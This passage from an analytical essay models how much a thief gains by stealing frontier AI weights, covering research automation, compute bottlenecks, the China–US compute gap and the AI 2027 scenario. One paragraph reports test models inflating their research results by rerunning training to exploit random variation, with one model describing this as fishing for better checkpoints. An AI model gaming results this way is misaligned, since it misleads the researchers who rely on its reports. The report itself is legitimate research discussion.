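Even with full automation, progress can stall after a growth spurt if AI improves only one of two necessary processes. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for this case. If the compute costs of the two processes add up and their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI improves only A₂, a 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by nearly 1% while that process uses nearly all the compute, but by only 0.5% once it uses half. The AI workforce then grows correspondingly less.

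The acceleration can end early. If a thief's AI models do all the research on A₂, again with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, overall progress accelerates only while the process that AI can improve uses more than 88% of the compute. If that share starts at 95%, the acceleration ends when software is about 2.4 times as efficient as at the start. Efficiency keeps rising after that, but it cannot exceed 20 times its original level unless something improves the other process.

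Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most with work whose results people or programs can check cheaply, such as making a model run on less compute or getting better answers out of it. They expect less help with new architectures, because testing those is expensive. A thief might be able to copy better architectures from published work, which would raise A₁ and could start another spurt of progress, though its timing would depend on other people's discoveries.

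### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's figure for August 2026, that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development, is the closest thing to a published measurement of α. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded how automated it was. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

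An α of 26% limits research effort to 2.2 times what the human staff could do alone, while an α of 90% would allow up to 370 times. Collaboration still takes up people's time, so 26% is probably closer to the true value. Even that may be too high, since people supervise the work that Claude leads.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a separate METR investigation into the result of this work. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This fits an α of 26%, which would let AI speed up progress by a factor of up to about 1.7 if λ is 0.7. However, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check that conclusion because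 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

### Inventing methods and judging results

Models perform less well when tested on whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain that the human researchers had found. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

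Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as a way "to fish for better checkpoints." People therefore had to check everything the models reported. A thief would have to do the same, which would take up the time of its scarcest researchers.

Newer models did better but still fell short of the paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper during training, so they too had difficulty carrying out a known idea. Other tests point to different weaknesses. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, in which agents could do the engineering, but the researchers whose questions they were working on rejected their papers. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found in its own autonomous research trials that no model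 produced a fundamentally new method, though the better models chose their experiments more wisely and interpreted noisy results more carefully.

These results are compatible with a large speedup at Anthropic, because a developer can use AI for engineering while its staff choose projects and reject bad results. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this division of labor in November 2026. AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A thief without experienced researchers would gain the model's engineering ability but lack much of the judgment that a developer's staff provide.

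AI may soon take over that judgment from humans. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

### How quickly the human share could shrink

Tadepalli estimates the pace of automation from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2023, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 131 days. In November 2026, METR reported that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

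Tadepalli uses the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests to convert horizons into the share of research that AI can automate. On that basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people do 74% of the work now, a year of doublings every 131 days would reduce their share to about 6%. But Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to additional compute. A thief that matched the leaders' software progress on fixed hardware would still need people for about 23% of the work after a year.

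This calculation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Tasks also differ in ways other than length. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but often fail at complex debugging. If the hardest tasks are hard for reasons other than length, the last part of the human share could shrink much more slowly than the first.

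How much a thief gains therefore depends heavily on the date of the theft. A model stolen in August 2026 might have doubled a thief's research effort, while one stolen a year or two later might multiply it a hundredfold. A thief with an early model would have to raise α by training a successor that can do research tasks the stolen model cannot. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, from a fairly vague prompt. A thief could use that ability to make cheaper copies, but copies that can only do the same research tasks would not raise α.

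## How compute growth limits software progress

Even if a stolen model could do every research task, the thief would need chips to test its ideas. The thief would use compute to run copies of the model as research labor, to run experiments (such as training a small model to test a new method), and to train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments used the other 90%.

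A better model lets the same chips supply more labor, but the extra labor speeds up research only as far as it can make up for a shortage of experiments. The earlier examples of a closed feedback loop left out experiments and held compute fixed. Suppose instead that the thief's compute grows at a steady rate g_C and is always divided among the three uses in the same proportions.

### Long-run growth with more chips every year

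When software improves at a constant rate g_A, that rate is r times the growth rate of research effort. The long-run effect of a theft therefore depends on how fast research effort can grow afterward.

If experiments are so cheap that only AI labor matters, research effort is C × A and grows at the rate g_C + g_A. Setting g_A equal to r(g_C + g_A) and solving gives

g_A = g_C · r/(1 − r)

for r below 1. With r = 0.7 and chips growing at 0.5 a year, the added chips alone would make software grow at 0.35. That growth enlarges the AI workforce, which adds another 0.7 × 0.35 to software growth, and so on. All these contributions add up to 1.17.

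A human staff growing at 0.5 a year would produce software growth of 0.35 a year. Gaining the loop therefore more than triples the thief's long-run growth rate, even though r is below 1 and progress would fade if compute stayed fixed. But the increase takes years. If λ is 0.7 and the copies initially do only as much work as the staff they replace, software growth rises from 0.35 to 0.44 after one year, 0.64 after three and 1.09 after ten. If the thief stopped adding chips on the day of the theft, growth would instead fall to 0.17 after ten years.

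Experiments usually matter too. Economists often combine two inputs in a Cobb-Douglas product, which gives each a fixed weight. If labor L has the weight a and experiments E have the rest, research effort is

R = L^a E^(1−a)

Labor is still proportional to C × A, but the number of experiments grows only with the thief's chips. Research effort then grows at g_C + a·g_A, so

g_A = g_C · r/(1 − a·r)

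Growth now stays finite as long as a·r is below 1. Ho and Whitfill put a at about one third because they think AI developers spend roughly two thirds of their research money on compute. With that value of a, progress would accelerate without limit only if r were above 3. Their central estimates of r for language models and computer vision are below 2, although their range for language models extends slightly above 3.

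Experiments may also be essential, which means that labor cannot replace them beyond some point. This is the case when σ, here the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments, is below 1. AI labor grows faster than the number of experiments, so experiments eventually set the pace. Research effort then grows at the rate g_C, and

g_A = r · g_C

The table compares long-run software growth under these assumptions for a thief whose staff and chips were both growing at 0.5 a year:

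| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the theft | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After the theft, if only AI labor matters | 1.17 | keeps accelerating | keeps accelerating |
| If labor has a weight of one third | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| If experiments are essential | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

If experiments are essential, the theft has only a level effect for this thief. It would have a growth-rate effect for a thief that could buy chips faster than it could hire researchers. Suppose r is 0.7, the thief's staff grows at 0.2 a year and its chips grow at 0.5. Before the theft, researchers are the scarce input and software grows at 0.14 a year in the long run. A model that could replace them would raise that rate to 0.35, but no stolen model could raise it further. An organization with plenty of chips and few researchers therefore has more lasting growth to gain than one with plenty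 of researchers and few chips.

### How much labor can do without more experiments

When experiments are essential, σ determines the size of the level effect. Suppose labor and experiments have equal weights and the thief starts with one unit of each. If σ is 0.5, research effort is

R = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/E)

Ten times as much labor raises R to 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited labor can only double R. If the thief's research effort was already growing at 0.5 a year, permanently doubling it would equal 1.4 years of normal progress. If labor had a weight of one third, unlimited labor would raise R to 1.5 instead of 2.

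The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1:

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | With unlimited labor | Most time the theft could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.4 years |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 3.5 years |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 6.9 years |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same kind of calculation to examine the case against rapid software progress. An estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7, which would mean AI labor could speed up research at most about sixfold. Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits between twofold and a hundredfold. However, factories may be a poor guide to AI research. Economists also usually measure σ where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold,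 while a thief with a research-automating model could change the ratio of labor to experiments a thousandfold.

### What AI developers' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, compute prices from the cost of renting chips, and wages from company accounts or, where there were none, from job postings and salary websites.

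The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a developer should use much more compute per employee if compute and employees are close substitutes, but hardly any more if it needs them in fixed proportions. The slope of the relationship between relative prices and compute per employee is therefore an estimate of σ.

In the baseline model, where the inputs are labor and compute, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to compute prices would come with about 28% more research compute per employee. If the estimate is right, labor can replace experiments, and the formula for AI labor alone describes long-run growth.

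Whitfill and Wu then estimated a second model, which assumes that larger AI models need larger experiments. It replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more of these frontier experiments.

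The two models give different results because the same spending is a response to falling prices in one and rising prices in the other. Developers have been spending a growing share of their budgets on compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a thousand times larger. The first model measures compute itself, which got cheaper, so the growing share suggests that developers can substitute it for other inputs. The second model measures frontier experiments, which now cost a hundred times as much, so the growing share suggests that developers cannot replace them with other inputs.

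The baseline has better data, but accounting for training compute moved its estimate of σ from strong substitution to none, which should not have happened if its inputs were the right ones. The frontier model also has a serious problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the model's close fit is not good evidence for it.

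Their checks with other samples and prices mostly keep the two models apart:

| Version | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold at 1. Even the baseline therefore does not firmly establish that labor can replace compute without limit. The difference might not matter in practice for a long time, because with equal weights and a σ of 0.89, more labor could still raise research effort about 300-fold.

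Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A thief's prospects depend heavily on which model is closer to the truth. If r is 0.7 and the thief's chips grow at 0.5 a year, software would grow at 1.17 a year in the long run under the baseline model, but at no more than 0.35 under the frontier model. Reaching 0.35 would require the number of frontier experiments to grow as fast as the thief's chips. If the thief enlarged its training runs at that same rate, the number of experiments would stay constant and progress would eventually fade.

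### Methods that need large training runs

The size of a thief's training runs also matters, because some methods, including the transformer, help much more when compute is plentiful. To measure this, Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, in models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level, which takes more compute.

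If these trends extend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer made training an estimated 352 times as efficient at that scale. Splitting compute better between model size and training data made it another 3.7 times as efficient.

The revised version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper estimates the total gain in efficiency since 2012 at 3,360-fold, about half the figure in the first version. Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this gain. For very small training runs, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. The large figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated far beyond the models the team trained, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change them a lot.

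A thief limited to small training runs could therefore steal the victim's best methods but gain much less from them than the victim does. It would still have the stolen model, including abilities it could not have produced with its own hardware. But to train an equally good model from scratch with a tenth of the victim's training compute, it would need software ten times as efficient. It would be even further behind if the stolen methods work less well in small training runs.

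A developer without much compute could also reject good methods after testing them in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method might make small models worse and large ones better. Copies of a stolen model could therefore propose thousands of methods without the thief learning which ones improve large models.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of software that depends on scale. Let T be training compute, and let a model's capability be

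min(A, T) × T

For example, a thief with training compute T of 100 and software A of 50 has a capability of 5,000. Doubling A raises capability to 10,000, but further software improvements are useless until the thief gets more training compute. From then on, capability grows at twice the growth rate of T, whatever the value of r. Stealing software therefore has at most a level effect on the thief's models, however much the thief steals.

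However, the same appendix offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. Economists call it directed technical change when researchers look for inventions that use whatever is plentiful. A thief with fixed hardware could have its AI workforce look for methods that work well in small runs, as some university labs already do. There is little historical evidence of how far this could go, because the developers with the most researchers have had little reason to try.

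### Getting more out of each experiment

Those who expect rapid software progress also argue that if training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Forethought thinks this undermines the whole objection, because the objection assumes that one essential input stays fixed. In the growth formulas, experiments would then rise with C × A, as labor does, so research effort would too, whatever the value of σ. Long-run growth would again be g_C · r/(1 − r).

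This argument fails if only frontier experiments are informative. An efficiency gain applies equally to an experiment and to the large training run it informs, so the number of frontier experiments stays the same. Forethought replies that the number of frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, so software progress should have slowed if these experiments were essential.

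Whitfill and Wu's assumptions lead to a similar difficulty. If the number of frontier experiments was constant from 2014 to 2024 and labor could not replace them, research effort could hardly have grown. With β above zero, software progress would then have faded, but it remained fast. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection, but weaker evidence against a milder form. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the measured progress came from using the transformer at larger scales rather than from new discoveries.

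Researchers might also be able to predict a method's performance at full scale from small experiments. If each experiment is a thousandth of the size of the largest run, they can run a thousand of them with the compute that the largest run would use. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ratio like this raises the level of research effort but does not change the conditions for accelerating progress. To change those conditions, experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to the largest runs. AI researchers might manage this for a while by getting better at prediction, but methods that work only at scale would limit how small experiments could get.

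Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 900 times as much labor, in the form of 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing at its recent pace. The researchers expected AI progress to be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

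With equal weights and no duplicated work, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labor implies a σ of about 0.5, and a twentyfold speedup implies about 0.93. These values are rough because the researchers were estimating AI progress as a whole. Both are below 1, which would make experiments essential in the long run, but the level effect could still be anywhere from small to very large.

The researchers saw several ways to learn more from the same chips:

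- AI workers could watch every experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear.
- They could catch subtle mistakes, including experiments that run correctly but answer the wrong question.
- They could run many more small experiments, which cost more in coding time than in compute.
- They could work on prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which need relatively few chips.

They disagreed about how much better AI could get at choosing experiments. One thought that many people were already good at it and that noisy results limited further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so picking more of those could help a great deal. One pointed out that small runs might miss some improvements, since reinforcement learning from human feedback improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. These are the opinions of five people the interviewers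 knew professionally, given in March 2024, before AI agents did much research.

Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks is more optimistic. It argues that σ is higher in the long run than in the short run because companies find new ways to use an abundant input over time, and that fast-thinking AI workers could reorganize research within weeks. It also argues that developers have many routes to better AI and need only one that works without many more experiments. It concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly on the grounds that it is implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. This range is a judgment informed by conversations with researchers. Even so, the note gives only a 10–40% chance that software improvements could match the effect of 100,000 times as much training compute within a year on fixed hardware.

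### Experiments that could settle the question

A developer could estimate σ with the kind of experiment that Cunningham and colleagues propose, in which teams get random amounts of labor and compute. It could give some teams 100 times as much AI labor as others and, independently, give some teams ten times as much compute for experiments. With equal weights, the extra labor would have these effects:

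| σ | Gain in research effort with little compute | Gain with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |

One test would be to increase research labor by the same factor at a low and a high level of compute. If research effort rose by the same factor at both levels, the Cobb-Douglas formula would be about right. If it rose much more with plentiful compute, experiments would be essential. A tenfold increase in labor would be too small for this test because the predicted results are too close together. At the lower level of compute, it would raise research effort 2.8 times if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is 0.83, and 3.2 times if σ is 1, as the Cobb-Douglas formula assumes.

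The developer would then have to test the winning methods in much larger training runs, since a team with little compute might find many improvements that work only on small models. Ho and Whitfill point out that few organizations have enough compute to test methods at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

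METR tested part of this question by having AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress leveled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' spending covered both their own running costs and the chips for their experiments, so it is unclear whether they ran short of ideas or could not run enough experiments.

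## The thief's progress compared with the victim's

Compute also determines how fast the thief progresses relative to the victim, which still has the model and usually has more chips to run it on. The thief can therefore progress faster than it did before the theft and still fall further behind the victim.

### The same climb with fewer chips

Suppose the thief has just taken the victim's weights and methods, so both start at the same software level. AI models do all the research at both organizations, and neither adds any chips. The victim has compute C and the thief has a fraction c of it. When its software is at level A, the victim's progress is

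dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1−β+λ)

The thief's equation has cC in place of C, so at any given software level the thief progresses at c^λ times the victim's speed. This factor is the same at every level, so the thief takes c^(−λ) times as long to reach each milestone, or about 6.4 times as long with c = 0.07 and λ = 0.7. A level that the victim reaches in two months would take the thief about 13 months.

The thief follows the same path as the victim, but more slowly. After one year, the thief is where the victim was after eight weeks. The thief falls about ten months further behind every year, whatever the returns to software research, r.

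The gap in software quality does depend on r, because r determines whether progress slows down or speeds up as software improves. If both start at A = 1 and the victim's software is improving at the rate g, then for any r below 1 the victim's level after t years is

A = (1 + (β−λ)gt)^(1/(β−λ))

For the thief, g is smaller by the factor c^λ. After a long time, the 1 inside the brackets becomes negligible, and the ratio of the thief's level to the victim's settles at

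c^(λ/(β−λ)) = c^(r/(1−r))

At r = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so a thief with 7% of the victim's compute ends up with software 7% as good as the victim's. At r = 0.7 the exponent is 2.3, and the thief's software ends up only 0.2% as good. At r = 1 both grow exponentially, but the victim's software grows at a higher rate, so the ratio of the thief's software to the victim's keeps falling. Above r = 1 the gap widens faster and faster.

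The table shows how many times better the victim's software is than the thief's, with c = 0.07, λ = 0.7 and the victim improving at a rate of 1 a year at the start:

| Years after the theft | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 13 | 60 |
| 10 | 28 | 4,700 | beyond the model's range |
| Long run | 500 | no limit | no limit |

In the first year, r has little effect on the gap between the thief and the victim. Even at r = 0.7, where the gap has a limit, the gap is still far below that limit after ten years.

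The theft can still be very valuable to this thief. If human researchers had been improving the thief's software at 0.05 a year, the stolen model would triple that rate to about 0.155, though the victim would still be improving more than six times as fast as the thief.

### When both keep adding chips

Now suppose that the thief and the victim both expand their compute at the rate g_C, and that r is below 1. Their software eventually grows at the same rate, and the ratio of levels again settles at c^(r/(1−r)). The difference is that the delay stops growing too. In the long run, the thief is behind by

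ln(1/c)/g_C

years. This is how long the thief needs to reach the number of chips that the victim has today. With c = 0.07 and compute growing at 0.5 a year, it is 5.3 years.

Neither r nor λ appears in this formula. It also holds if research needs experiments as well as labor, as long as software growth settles at a constant rate. What changes is how much better the victim's software becomes over those 5.3 years. If labor has a weight a in research effort, the exponent on c is r/(1 − a·r). If experiments are essential, the exponent is just r:

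| Victim's long-run advantage in software | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI labor matters | 500 times | no limit | no limit |
| Labor has a weight of one third | 11 times | 54 times | 1,100 times |
| Experiments are essential | 6.4 times | 14 times | 41 times |

A shortage of experiments helps the thief relative to the victim. It weakens the feedback loop for both, but the victim stood to gain more from it because it has more chips.

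Where the gap has a limit, a single theft does not change that limit for a thief that would eventually have automated its research anyway. The thief briefly catches up with the victim, then falls behind again, and its delay approaches a value that depends only on the two stocks of chips.

### Compute in China and the United States

The 7% figure comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026). It compares Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, among the largest data centers in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

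Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on Horinger's roofs in satellite images and estimated how much heat they could remove. From this, they estimated that four buildings have a capacity of 286 megawatts. They used Huawei's chip sales to infer that the three buildings already running hold about 113,000 of its Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity. If the thief had only Horinger and the victim had Colossus 2, that interval would put c between 3% and 12%, and at λ = 0.7 the thief would take between 4 and 11 times as long as the victim to reach each milestone.

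This comparison is between single sites, but a Chinese developer could use several data centers at once. Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Estimates for whole countries are less lopsided. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

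Parrack also compares single companies. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack thinks this might make the American lab's research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. That implies a λ of about 0.5, lower than the 0.7 used here. A lower λ favors the thief, because more of the victim's extra research duplicates work it is already doing.

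| Comparison | Thief's share (c) | Time per milestone, λ = 0.5 | Time per milestone, λ = 0.7 | Long-run delay if compute grows at 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger and Colossus 2 | 0.07 | 3.8 times | 6.4 times | 5.3 years |
| China and the United States (Parrack) | 0.11 | 3.0 times | 4.7 times | 4.4 years |
| China and the United States (Wang) | 0.14 | 2.6 times | 3.9 times | 3.9 years |
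| Leading Chinese and American labs (Parrack) | 0.29 | 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 2.5 years |

The value of c should count only compute used for research. If the victim uses most of its chips to serve customers while the thief puts everything into research, c is higher than it would be if calculated from their total chips. The victim may also slow its research on purpose. Parrack argues that the United States could do this for safety and still match China's speed using a fraction of its own compute.

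Smuggling makes every estimate of c uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is over five times the capacity of the four buildings at Horinger.

Chinese manufacturers will probably not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. At those ratios, Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of this memory would raise that to only about 11%.

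In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could make chips in significant amounts by the early 2030s if the United States enforces its sanctions as poorly as it does now. Strict enforcement could delay this until the late 2030s. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if AI begins to improve itself rapidly only in the 2030s. A theft in 2027 and the same theft in 2035 could therefore leave the thief with very different values of c.

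### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies have also used American chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. The rule also applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

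The rule also adds license requirements for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American users. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions on chip exports.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely. If that interval depended only on the speed of automated research, then at λ = 0.7 doubling it would correspond to losing about 63% of Moonshot's compute. But the interval also depends on training time, and a lab that lost half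 its chips would take twice as long to complete the same training run.

A second Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November 2026. One source said the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

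Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times that size. Better designs like this could offset a shortage of chips. But to keep pace with a victim at c = 0.07 and λ = 0.7, a thief would have to be, and stay, 6.4 times as productive with the same research effort.

### The theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027

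The theft in AI 2027 fits this pattern well. The scenario follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

The scenario tracks such effects with a progress multiplier, which is the ratio of a company's algorithmic progress to what it would achieve in the same time without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take but excludes gains from adding compute. Two companies with the same multiplier can progress at different speeds, because each is compared with its own pace without AI.

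In the scenario, China has 10% of the world's AI compute by August 2027, almost all of it working for DeepCent. OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and trained it further, but progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. Its AI gives it a research multiplier of 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain. DeepCent is two months behind, and the gap is expected to grow.

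The formula gives a similar result. With half of OpenBrain's compute and λ = 0.7, DeepCent would progress at 62% of OpenBrain's speed and fall about 0.4 months further behind each month, or 2.3 months over the six months from the theft to August. The match is partly luck, because at the time of the theft China had moved only 40% of its AI compute into its main secure site, people were still doing some of the research, and Chinese spies continued to supply algorithmic secrets.

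Measured in months, DeepCent's position has improved. Measured in software, it has become worse:

| | Mid-2026 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCent's delay | 6 months | 2 months |
| OpenBrain's progress multiplier during that delay | 1.5 | between 10 and 25 |
| The gap in months of unassisted research | 9 | between 20 and 50 |

The theft has a level effect, because it removes most of the existing gap at once. It also seems to have a growth-rate effect. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, its multiplier in August would have been about 3, as OpenBrain's was in February, instead of 10.

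OpenBrain reached a multiplier of 10 in June, when its software was about as good as DeepCent's is in August. DeepCent already had AI models of its own, so the theft mainly moved it further along the path it was already on, to a point where progress is faster. The difference in pace between the two companies comes from their compute, which the theft did not change.

The scenario also shows how pooling compute can change the result. The United States has seven times as much compute as China, but China has concentrated its compute in one company, so OpenBrain has only twice as much as DeepCent. The White House considers using emergency powers to give OpenBrain the data centers of other American companies, which would raise its share of compute to 50%. DeepCent would then need 3.1 times as long as OpenBrain to reach each milestone, up from 1.6 times.

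The scenario's multipliers look less speculative than they did in 2025. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which Mowshowitz says is several months ahead of the scenario. METR measured overall capabilities, whereas the scenario's multipliers cover only algorithmic progress. AI 2027 assumes that half of AI progress normally comes from algorithms and half from compute, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the overall pace. On that assumption, Anthropic in October 2026 was already progressing about as fast as OpenBrain is when it loses Agent-2, although METR attributed only most of the acceleration to AI.

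In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The company had said only that it might cross it imminently.

The compute ratio in the scenario is more favorable to the thief than current estimates. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 between leading labs, a thief would fall 3.5 months behind in the first six months instead of 2.3.

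### A victim that cannot be sure of winning

A theft can matter to the victim even if the thief has little chance of catching up. In an online debate about secrecy and security at AI companies, one participant imagined a developer, X, with a model that automates 90% of AI research. X has enough compute to train a much better model in four months and a roughly superintelligent one in another four. A rival, Y, steals the first model's weights but has a fifth of the compute, so each of those steps takes it 20 months. Without the weights, Y would have needed 18 months to build a model similar to X's first one.

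Assuming that a fifth of the compute means five times the delay amounts to setting λ = 1. At λ = 0.7, each step would take Y about 12 months. On these central estimates, X finishes well before Y, taking 8 months while Y takes about 25 months at λ = 0.7 or 40 months at λ = 1.

The danger in this example comes from neither side knowing these numbers. After the theft, X can't rule out that Y will reach superintelligence in as little as five months. That is less time than X needs at full speed, so X has strong reasons to rush. Without the theft, Y would need at least another 12 months to get a comparable model, so X could count on 17 months before Y reached superintelligence. X could then put more than half of its compute into safety research and still have time to negotiate.

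Another participant thought that theft might make a race less intense. Countries that do not know how many weapons a rival has tend to build more in case they are behind. If each country could steal the other's best model, both would know how their models compared, and both would have less reason to rush for a lead they could not keep. This participant also doubted that a small organization could do much with stolen weights, since using them for anything dangerous would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute.

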